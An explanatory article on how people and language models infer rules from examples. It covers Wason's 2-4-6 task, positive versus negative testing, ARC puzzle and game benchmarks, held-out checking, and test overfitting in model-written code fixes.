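Gemini could sort shapes by colour code only because it could see the codes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) makes a general argument about this kind of extra information. It compares two ways of training a network to do a calculation in stages. For example, doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1, keeping only the last digit each time, gives 4, then 6, then 7. One network sees all the working so far, while the other sees only the current stage and passes its answer back.

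The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that training picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit the examples.
2. A network that sees all the working can base its rule on anything there, including a number from another stage that happens to equal the answer.
3. "Copy that number" can be shorter to describe than the real calculation, in which case training picks it.
4. A network that sees only the current stage can't copy the number, so the shortest rule open to it may be the real calculation.

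Yang and colleagues also prove that such a shortcut must fail on some stage it met in training when the surrounding text changes. This holds whenever the shortcut, which uses all the working, is strictly shorter than any rule that uses only the current stage. If its answers to those stages never changed with the surrounding text, it would work just as well on the stage alone, so there would be an equally short rule that uses only the current stage.

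The researchers tested the idea by planting shortcuts in training problems. In one set, a number from deep in the working always equalled the final answer. Both networks correctly solved every new problem that kept this link. When the researchers broke the link, the network with the full view was right 7% of the time and gave the planted number 93% of the time. The network with the restricted view was right 87% of the time.

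When no shortcut was planted, the two networks did equally well on problems about as long as those in training. On problems whose working was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the restricted network got 99.6% right and the other got 14%.

Whoever hides information has to know that it is irrelevant. Presenting the numbers in our three lists in no particular order would stop solvers from overfitting with "take the first", but it would also stop them from learning that rule if it was the intended one. The experiments used small networks trained from scratch on artificial problems, so a large model choosing a rule from a few examples in a prompt may not favour short descriptions in the same way.

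### Choices that resemble people's

In some tasks, models pick rules much as people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses an experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". They saw one to five objects at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answer. The rule could be as simple as "blue" or as complex as "the same shape as a yellow object".

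The language models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" instead of seeing the objects. Over four experiments, they matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier model, a Bayesian one that combines built-in logical concepts such as "and", "or" and "not". The language models also seemed to infer different kinds of rules from the Bayesian model, so they are probably not just doing the same calculation in another form.

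This is easier to reconcile with the ConceptARC results if we compare the input each solver received. "Medium blue rectangle" gives a model the same three features that a person sees (size, colour and shape). A grid of digits adds numerical order, which the pictures lack, and leaves the model to work out where the objects are. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this can only be part of the explanation.

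### Stating a rule and applying it

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), Qiu, Jiang and colleagues reported that language models were good at proposing rules but often failed to apply their own rules to particular cases. The models did well with the propose-and-filter method, in which a separate program applies the rules.

By 2025 that gap had largely closed for grids written as digits. For all three models, Beger and colleagues found that the output grid agreed with the stated rule in at least 92% of the cases they could judge. But with pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles and produced the correct grid for only 29%. For Gemini the figures were about 24% and 6%. This was mainly because the models misread the pictures, miscounting rows and columns or putting objects slightly out of place.

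A count of correct grids can therefore overstate or understate how often a model finds the intended rule. With digits, o3 got 76% of the grids right but found the intended rule for only 57% of the puzzles. With pictures, it found the intended rule more often than it got the grid right.

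## Choosing a new case to test, and why expecting a yes can hide the error

A solver who can ask about new cases doesn't have to rely on the shown examples. If they suspect that the rule for our lists is "take the first", they can make up another list and ask the setter for its output. Asking about [5, 1, 4] wouldn't separate that rule from "take the largest", because both give 5. They need a distinguishing input, which is one on which the two rules give different outputs, such as [2, 6, 4], where "take the first" gives 2 and "take the largest" gives 6.

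The two lists are equally easy to write down, but someone who has only "take the first" in mind has no obvious reason to prefer the second list.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, described what 29 psychology students did when they could choose their own cases. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate to each other, and asked them to discover it. The session went like this:

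1. The student wrote down three numbers and a reason for choosing them.
2. Wason said whether the numbers fitted the rule.
3. The student proposed more triples, and announced a rule only when highly confident of it.
4. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so and the student carried on. The session ended when the student found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

The intended rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 of the 29 had found the intended rule.

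The rule students most often announced first was that the numbers go up by two. Other common answers were consecutive even numbers, numbers that rise in equal steps, and a number followed by its double and its triple. Any three numbers that fit one of these rules also fit the actual rule, increasing order, so a student who tested only numbers that fit their own rule heard "yes" every time.

One 19-year-old's record shows how long this can go on:

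| Triple or announcement | Student's reason | Wason's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added each time | Yes |
| *Rule: add two each time* | | Wrong |
| 2, 6, 10 | Middle number is the average of the others | Yes |
| 1, 50, 99 | Same reason | Yes |
| *Rule: the middle number is the average of the others* | | Wrong |
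| 3, 10, 17 | Seven added each time | Yes |
| 0, 3, 6 | Three added each time | Yes |
| *Rule: the gaps between neighbours are equal* | | Wrong |
| 12, 8, 4 | Same number subtracted each time | No |
| *Rule: add the same number each time* | | Wrong |
| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order | Yes |
| *Rule: any three numbers in order* | | Right |

The last triple was the first with unequal steps, so it was the first that could show that equal steps didn't matter. The single "no", for 12, 8, 4, could not show this, because "add the same number each time" already excludes a falling triple if the number has to be positive. Only a "yes" to a triple that the rule excludes can show that the rule is too narrow.

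The students whose first announced rule was right had tested an average of 8 triples before announcing it, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong. Wason also counted how many of each student's triples conflicted with the reasons the student had given and how many were compatible with them. The ratio of conflicting to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Of those 22, 15 tried no conflicting triples.

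The ratio is a rough measure because Wason compared each reason with its own triple and all the later ones, so a student who kept changing their mind would get a high ratio without trying to refute anything. Six students is also a small group. But the difference is large, and it's hard to see how anyone could have found the rule by testing only triples that rise by two.

Students did not always give up a rule when Wason told them it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, their next triple still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was a new one. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a mispronounced word.

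### Why "goes up by two" is a sensible first guess

Suppose someone had picked 2-4-6 at random from all the triples between 1 and 100 that fit the intended rule. There are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples in increasing order, and only 96 that rise by two (from 1-3-5 to 96-98-100). By the size principle, which favours the rule that accepts fewer cases, 2-4-6 is then much stronger evidence for the narrow rules:

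| Rule | Triples between 1 and 100 | Support from 2-4-6, compared with "any increasing numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | 161,700 | 1 |
| Rising in equal steps | 2,450 | 66 times |
| Rising by two | 96 | 1,684 times |
| Consecutive even numbers | 48 | 3,369 times |
| A number, its double and its triple | 33 | 4,900 times |

Even a student who started out thinking "any increasing numbers" was a hundred times as plausible as "rising by two" would have ended up favouring the narrower rule by about 17 to 1.

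But the size principle doesn't apply, because Wason did not pick 2-4-6 at random. He designed the task so that students would meet plausible rules that were too narrow, and 2-4-6 fits many of them.

If a student assumes a random draw anyway and then tests only triples that rise by two, the answers can't correct the mistake. 8-10-12 is certain to get a "yes" under both "rising by two" and "any increasing numbers", so neither that answer nor ten more like it would change the odds between the two rules.

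These answers do eliminate other rules. A "yes" for 8-10-12 rules out "numbers which add up to twelve", which one student announced, and a "yes" for 1-3-5 rules out "consecutive even numbers". A student's growing confidence may therefore have had some basis, but these tests could not have eliminated the rival rule that mattered.

### Whether this is confirmation bias

Psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence of *confirmation bias*, a tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief rather than evidence against it. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) thought this misdescribed what the students were doing. In their account, people rely on *positive tests*, in which they try a case that fits their candidate rule and so expect a "yes". In a *negative test*, they would try a case that doesn't fit the rule and expect a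 "no".

A positive test is not necessarily a safe one, because the answer may be "no". Whether that can happen depends on how the guess relates to the intended rule. For a student whose guess is "rising by two", the possibilities are:

| Intended rule | Compared with the guess | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Broader | None | 2-4-7 gets a yes |
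| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1-3-5 gets a no | None |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1-3-5 gets a no | 4-6-2 gets a yes |
| Rising by two | The same | None | None |

If the intended rule is "consecutive even numbers", a student who makes only negative tests is the one who goes wrong. A triple that doesn't rise by two can't consist of consecutive even numbers in order, so every negative test gets the expected "no". (A guess could also have no cases in common with the intended rule, and every positive test would then refute it. That can't happen here because 2-4-6 fits both.)

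Klayman and Ha conclude that "seeking disconfirmation" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean testing cases that should get a "no" if the guess is right, or testing the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong. The two coincide in Wason's task but not in many others.

They also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess when the solver doesn't know how it relates to the intended rule. For example, suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have an illness, and a doctor has a theory that also picks out 100 people, of whom 50 are ill:

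1. The theory wrongly includes 50 healthy people and misses 50 who are ill. These numbers must be equal, because the theory picks out as many people as are ill.
2. A positive test examines one of the 100 people picked out by the theory. It finds a mistake 50 times in 100.
3. A negative test examines one of the other 9,900. It finds a mistake 50 times in 9,900, or about 0.5% of the time.

The positive test is 99 times as likely as the negative test to show that the theory is wrong. In general, if the guess and the intended rule each accept a share p of all cases, the positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess. It is the better test for finding an error whenever p is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that p is usually that low, since people mostly try to explain uncommon things, such as a disease or a fault.

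The 2-4-6 task meets one of these conditions and badly fails the other. If the three numbers can come in any order and can repeat, there are a million triples between 1 and 100, and only 16% of them are increasing. But only 96 triples fit the guess "rising by two", so the guess is far too narrow, and it is wrong only about triples it excludes. Positive tests therefore could not refute it, whereas a student who wrote down three numbers at random would have had about a 16% chance of refuting it on each attempt.

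The best test also depends on which mistakes do the most harm. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should follow up on the applicants they judged competent, which is a positive test. With a dangerous infectious disease, it may matter more to find infected people who were judged healthy, which calls for negative tests.

Klayman and Ha's reply explains why people favour positive tests, but it is less of an excuse for the students' confidence. Wason had asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident, and most announced a wrong one after three or four triples. But he had also asked them to use as few triples as possible, which can't have encouraged them to test widely. According to Klayman and Ha, people test more widely when they have plenty of chances and no pressure to decide quickly.

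In 1980 the psychologist Ryan Tweney and colleagues ran the same task but answered "DAX" for increasing triples and "MED" for all others, instead of "yes" and "no". With this small change in wording, people were much more successful, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and made positive tests of each. For example, a student who thinks DAX means "rising by two" might try 2-4-7, hoping to find a MED. The answer is DAX, which refutes the student's guess even though the student wasn't trying to refute it.

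### Language models on the same task

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a version of the task. That count includes three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 twice, because each ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model played 80 episodes.

An episode began with a triple that fitted four rules, including the intended one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The model then guessed the rule, proposed a triple and was told whether that triple fitted the intended rule. It repeated this 45 times. Unlike Wason's students, it was never told whether a guess was right. An episode counted as a success if any guess matched the intended rule. Another language model judged whether they matched, and when a person checked 200 of these judgments, 198 were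 correct.

To measure confirmation bias, the researchers had a model turn each guess into a short Python program and ran it on the triple proposed next. A test counted as positive if the program accepted the triple and negative if it didn't. They divided the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones, counting only tests up to the first correct guess.

With the plain instructions, all eleven made more positive tests than negative ones. The ratio of negative to positive tests ranged from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without it. The success rate ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of episodes, and each time it had stated the rule before making any tests.

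Within each group of models, those with and those without reasoning, a higher ratio tended to go with more success. But turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models raised their success while the ratio fell:

| Model | Rule found only after testing: no reasoning | With reasoning | Negative tests per 100 positive: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 13% | 35 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 21% | 72 | 19 |
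| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 26% | 50 | 14 |

The middle columns leave out episodes in which the first guess was already right, so reasoning did help the models learn from their tests. They didn't choose more negative tests when they reasoned, so they probably made better use of the answers. A model that reasons can check a new guess against every earlier triple before stating it, whereas one that replies at once may repeat a guess already ruled out.

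Another reason, based on Klayman and Ha's argument, is that many of the intended rules in this study were narrow, and for those a positive test can be the right one. If a model guesses "contains a prime" and the intended rule is "all prime", no negative test can refute the guess, because a triple with no primes fails both rules. A positive test such as 4-7-10 refutes it, but the ratio still counts that test as a sign of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the general objection and reply that their rules are mostly broad, but three of their 16 test rules ("all prime", "all cubes" and "all end with 1") each accept fewer than 1% of triples.

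### Two prompts borrowed from studies of people

The researchers then tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's task.

*Think-in-Opposites* tells the solver to pick one feature of an example, make up a triple with the opposite feature, and see whether it still fits. If it does, the feature probably doesn't matter. Starting from 2-4-6, the solver could notice that the numbers are even and try 1-3-5, which fits. The solver could then notice the equal steps and try 2-4-7, which also fits. Reversing the order to 6-4-2 gets a "no", so order seems to matter. The method produces useful tests even if the solver hasn't thought of a rival rule.

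*Dual-Goal* uses the DAX and MED labels. The model has to state a rule for each, and hears "DAX" or "MED" after every test.

| Model, with reasoning | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% |
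| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| Average | 42% | 55% | 57% |

For the six models that used reasoning, success rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two prompts. For the five that didn't, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10% and found the rule only when its first guess was right. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately.

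The improvement also depended on the type of rule. For rules about sign, such as "all negative" or "mixed signs", Dual-Goal raised the average success of the six reasoning models from about 14% to 72%. For rules about number properties, such as "all prime", it lowered success from about 65% to 57%. This roughly fits Klayman and Ha's analysis. The sign rules each accept at least 12% of triples, so a first guess is likely to be too narrow, and only negative tests can reveal that. Several of the number rules are so narrow that negative tests help much less.

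More negative tests can't fully explain the improvement. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, but its ratio of negative to positive tests hardly changed (0.36 to 0.37). The instructions may have led it to choose more informative tests of both kinds.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules that fitted the starting triple and told them each was equally likely. With plain instructions and only four tests, the models found the rule in 69% to 79% of episodes. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models but raised their success rate by at most two percentage points. Much of the difficulty in the main task therefore seems to be thinking of the right rule, as it is for people.

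### Training a model to test differently

Because a prompt helps only when someone remembers to use it, Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the habit permanent by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. They recorded 72,000 tests that a model had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then trained a model to produce the same tests when given only the plain instructions. They used different rules for training and for measuring success.

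After training on its own tests, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64%, slightly higher than with the prompt. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own tests, and to 59% after training on the larger model's tests.

To test whether the habit carried over, the researchers used a task that psychologists devised for children. A machine switches on when certain objects are placed on it, and the solver has to work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them, any of them or exactly one. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these problems, up from 57% before training. The original model solved 86% when given a version of Think-in-Opposites written for the task. Qwen3-8B improved only from 32% to 34%.

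The models also tried competition mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, fine-tuning raised the share that Qwen3-8B eventually solved from 33% to 60%. Qwen3-32B's rise from 73% to 80% could be chance. It's less clear that better testing explains the gain in mathematics, because the comparison had no model fine-tuned on tests from the plain instructions. Extra practice in long, multi-turn reasoning could account for some of it.

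### Games whose rules the solver must discover

Wason's students knew they were looking for a rule about three numbers, and a bad test wasted a minute at most. In ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, solvers are not told what kind of rule to look for, and a bad test can do more than waste time. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games with no instructions, stated rules or stated goal. The solver sees a coloured grid of 64 × 64 cells, takes an action and sees what changes. Each game has several levels.

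The score depends on how many levels the solver completes and how many actions it takes compared with people new to the game. Every experiment, such as pressing a button to see what it does, therefore uses up an action that could have brought the solver closer to winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people have beaten each game, though some games are much harder than others. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only six of twelve finished another.

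Models can get stuck in these games much as Wason's students did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 formed a mistaken theory about timers and progress, then spent the opening making clicks that made sense only if the theory was true. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem in another game. It correctly identified that one thing mirrored another, but it kept considering other possibilities, including Tetris and Pong, and never acted on the right one.

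Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what the model can remember between actions. In the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the software that connected the model to the game (the *harness*) discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

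ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores for both on the semi-private games:

| Model | Set-up | Games | Score |
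|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, old material summarised | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| Claude and GPT models | Schema | Public | 86.1% to 99.2% |

Progress was very fast. In late July, the record official score was still 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that the model wrote down how each game worked as compact logical rules, in a shorthand it invented.

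### Writing the rules of a game as a program

*Schema* (2026), the last entry in the table, makes this a requirement. It is a harness in which a model has to express its theory of the game as a program and test the program against the moves it has already made. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The model describes the grid as objects with properties, such as a piece and its position.
2. It writes a program that takes this description and an action and works out what the game will look like next.
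3. The program runs on the recorded moves, and its predictions are compared with what actually happened.
4. If they don't match, the model revises the program, either by changing a rule or by changing which objects and properties it keeps track of.
5. The model uses the program to try out sequences of moves without spending any actions, then plays a good one in the real game.

With the official basic harness, four combinations of models and settings scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the public games, and none won more than six games. With Schema, the same models won between 22 and 25 of the 25 games.

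Removing parts of the system shows what they contribute. In one game, the model revised its program to work out which piece was active. The revision improved its predictions on the current level, but the share of all recorded moves it got right fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Without a check against the full history, the model would have kept that revision. The complete system's final program reproduced 99.6% of the history.

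Planning also matters. A version without the planning step had a program that passed all 252 checks on one level, but the model still worked out its route by hand and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system.

The strongest models may not need the program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, compared four versions of one system. In the simplest, the model described the game in words. The other three added, one at a time, a requirement to write a program, a request to simplify it, and an instruction to check it exactly against recorded moves. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version with all three additions always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used substantially more resources. GPT-5.5 did worse with only the program requirement than when it described the game in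 words.

Using only words, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. All these games were public before OpenAI released the model, so it may have had an advantage that wouldn't carry over to new games. The same caution applies to Schema's scores.

Rodionov also points out that a program can match every recorded move and still be wrong about situations that haven't come up. Suppose a piece has moved right five times across open floor. "Right moves the piece one square" fits all five moves, and so does "right moves the piece one square unless there is a wall in the way". Another move across open floor is a positive test that both rules pass. To find out which is wrong, the solver has to use an action to walk into a wall.

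## Checking a rule on cases it was not built from

A solver often can't ask about new cases. A programmer who pastes three lists into a chatbot may have no others, and the chatbot may have to answer without asking for more. The solver can still set aside part of the evidence, form a rule from the rest and check whether the rule predicts the part set aside.

### Keeping back one example of three

With three examples, a solver can form a rule from two and test it on the third, then repeat this twice so that each example is held out once. Statisticians call this *leave-one-out*.

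Suppose the solver sees only that [9, 2, 4] gives 9 and [7, 1, 5] gives 7, and proposes "take the largest odd number". On the third list, [8, 3, 6], that rule gives 3 instead of 8, so it fails the check. A solver who stores the examples and returns 0 for everything else fails whichever of the three lists is held out.

"Take the first" passes every round because each of the three lists begins with its largest number. Leave-one-out can catch a wrong rule only if the example left out differs from the others in a way that makes the rule fail.

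A solver on course for the right rule can also fail, because each round uses less evidence. The filing clerk's four folders were just enough to single out "urgent and foreign" from 82 conjunctions. With one folder missing, several conjunctions fit:

| Folder left out | Top drawer? | Conjunctions that fit the other three |
|---|---|---|
| urgent, paid, foreign, signed | yes | 13 |
| urgent, unpaid, foreign, unsigned | yes | 4 |
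| not urgent, paid, foreign, signed | no | 2 |
| urgent, paid, domestic, signed | no | 2 |

In every row, only "urgent and foreign" predicts the missing folder correctly. A clerk who picked at random from the conjunctions that fit would pass all four rounds about once in 208 attempts, yet the same clerk would be certain to find the intended rule if given all four folders. When every example is needed to eliminate a rival rule, none can be set aside for checking.

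Leave-one-out therefore tests a way of forming rules more than it tests any one rule. The rounds may produce three different rules, and the solver does not test the final rule, formed from all three examples, on a held-out case. The method is better suited to choosing between approaches. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes an ARC solver that uses it to decide which property of an object determines what happens to it. For each property, the solver trains a small neural network on all the shown pairs but one, tests it on the pair left out, and repeats this for every pair. It then builds the rule on the property with the best overall score.

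People find this hard to do fairly, because someone who has seen all three lists can't easily forget one. A model can be given only two of the lists in a new conversation.

### How reuse spoils a held-out case

A held-out case becomes less useful as the solver tries more rules on it. Suppose the solver tries ten wrong rules, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of passing, the same chance "take the first" has on a random list. The probability that all ten fail is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so at least one passes about 98% of the time.

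More held-out cases help, but trying more rules undoes the benefit:

| Wrong rules tried | At least one passes 1 case | At least one passes 3 cases | At least one passes 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 98% | 31% | 4% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 98% | 34% |

The solver may also use a failure to repair the rule. Suppose they try "take the first" on [2, 6, 4], learn that the answer is 6, and change the rule to "take the first number, or the second if it is larger". The new rule fits all four lists but gives 5 for [3, 5, 8], where the largest number is 8. The solver has now used the held-out case to build the rule, so they need another case to test it.

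*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that this kind of reuse can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out data. It also gives a method for safely checking many rules against the same data, even when an analyst chooses each rule after seeing earlier results. Another of its approaches uses description length. The idea is roughly that ten pass-or-fail answers have at most 2¹⁰ possible combinations, so a solver who responds to them by a fixed procedure can end up with at most 1,024 different rules. Under the bound on lucky survivors, the solver then needs 95 held-out cases to be 95% sure of an error rate no higher than 10%, compared with 29 for one rule chosen beforehand. Revealing the correct answers as well gives the solver far more to adapt to.

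### What a clean pass is worth

Suppose a solver tests a rule on 50 new cases, drawn at random from those where it will use the rule, and gets every answer right. If the rule were wrong on a share *e* of such cases, the chance of getting all 50 right would be (1 − *e*)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when *e* is 5.8%, so a perfect score gives 95% confidence that the rule's error rate is below about 6%.

| Fresh cases, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
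|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about ten cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation.

The 95% isn't the probability that this particular rule is good, which also depends on how plausible the rule was before the test.

The limit applies only to cases of the same kind as those tested. If the contest organisers always write the winner's score first, testing "take the first" on fifty of their lists doesn't show how well it works on lists in another order.

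### Five ways to use a rule

New cases with known answers usually take a lot of work to make, but researchers have written programs that make them for ARC puzzles. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), who also worked on the ConceptARC study, paired each of the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 with two programs. A *generator* produces new pairs of grids for the puzzle, and a *verifier* works out the correct output for any input. Working verifiers already existed for 394 puzzles, and the researchers wrote the other six.

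The usual ARC test asks for one output grid. PotARCin also asks a model to use the rule in five other ways:

| Task | What the model does | An equivalent for "take the largest" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Writes a program for the rule | Write `max(x)` |
| Classification | Judges whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | Reject "[5, 1, 4] gives 4" |
| Constrained generation | Makes up a new pair that follows it | Offer "[3, 8, 2] gives 8" |
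| Editing | Repairs a pair that breaks it | Correct "[2, 6, 4] gives 2" |
| Inversion | Finds an input that would produce a given output | For 7, offer [1, 7, 3] |

To pass Definition, a program had to be right on the original pairs, about 250 stored pairs, and 50 newly generated ones. To pass Classification, the model had to judge all five pairs correctly.

The researchers tested five models from 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort, and ran every puzzle twice. Each task began in a new conversation, so a model could not look back at its own program.

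| Model | Correct output grid | Correct program | All five tasks | Drop from output grid to all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% | 31 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 50 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 38 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 20.6% | 52 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% | 25 points |

The models' ranking also changes. Kimi K2.5 got the fewest grids right but passed all five tasks about as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

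Some of the drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass more tasks. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. To test whether the variety of tasks also mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Without constrained generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from models being unreliable from one attempt to the next, and less of it from the variety of tasks.

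The program scores are the most direct evidence about overfitting. The published counts imply that between about 5% and 10% of the programs that were right on every original pair, including the hidden test grid, were wrong on at least one of the additional pairs. Fifty new pairs seem to be enough to reveal most such errors. For the 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed, the researchers tested its programs on up to 10,000 more generated pairs, and no program that had passed later failed.

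Scores were much lower on P-ARC, 50 new puzzles the team made by hand. The models got 17% to 64% of the output grids right, wrote correct programs for 6% to 25% of the puzzles, and passed all five tasks on 1% to 8% of them. Some models had trained on the public puzzles, which may have raised their scores there. The new puzzles are also probably harder, and only members of the team checked that people could solve them.

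### New cases that the examples never settled

The main test used generators from ARC-GEN, whose new pairs closely resemble the originals. An older collection, RE-ARC, varies the puzzles more widely, and the share of correct programs fell to roughly 3% on its pairs.

For example, in one puzzle, every example grid has three rows and three columns, with one grey cell per row whose position determines the colour of the whole row. ARC-GEN keeps this layout, but RE-ARC also produces wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to which region contains the differently coloured cell. A program that checks the first, second and third columns is right on every original pair but fails on a grid nine cells wide.

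Beger and colleagues rightly object that a solver would have little reason to infer the wider rule from the examples. The examples don't determine the right answer for wide grids, just as the three lists don't determine it for [2, 6, 4], so the 3% doesn't mean that models misunderstood nearly all the puzzles. But it does show that passing every test on similar cases can reveal little about how a program handles a wider range. Someone who plans to use the program on wide grids needs to include a wide grid in the examples or the tests.

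Classification has a similar difficulty. A pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another rule that also fits the examples, and a model that accepts the pair is marked wrong.

### Finding the rule and applying it

The PotARCin results also help distinguish wrong rules from misapplied ones. Most of the programs that failed Definition ran normally but gave a wrong grid, and only 16% of the failures on the public puzzles came from programs that failed to load or crashed. The models had mostly written down the wrong rule, although a coding mistake can also produce a wrong grid.

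To look for mistakes in applying a rule, the researchers kept only the cases where a model's program was right on the original pairs, including the test grid. In those cases, the five models together still made mistakes on about 7% of the classification judgements, 16% of the generated pairs and 10% of the inversions.

They then checked each answer against the model's own program. The program agreed with 99.1% of the right answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones, so running it would have revealed about 79% of the errors.

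The contrast between 99.1% and 21.1% is partly a result of how the comparison works. A fully correct program can never match a wrong answer, so the 21.1% comes from programs that were also wrong on that case. The error rates of 7% to 16% are better evidence that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to use it.

Even some of these errors may have come from finding a different rule rather than misapplying the intended one. Each task began in a new conversation, so a model might have found the intended rule when it wrote the program and a different one when it classified the pairs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both.

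### Code that passes the tests its author can see

A software test gives a program some input and checks the result against a known answer, so it can serve as an example. Tests that a model can see while it writes the code are examples it has been shown, and any tests kept from it are held-out cases.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) studied test overfitting on 449 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Python projects. The issues came without tests for the new behaviour. For each issue, one system used a language model to write a fix, and another used the same model to write a test from the issue's text. The researchers then checked the fix with the project's real tests, which neither system had seen, and with existing tests for features that should still work.

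With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the model-written test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden or existing tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%). Both models are old, so these rates don't describe current ones.

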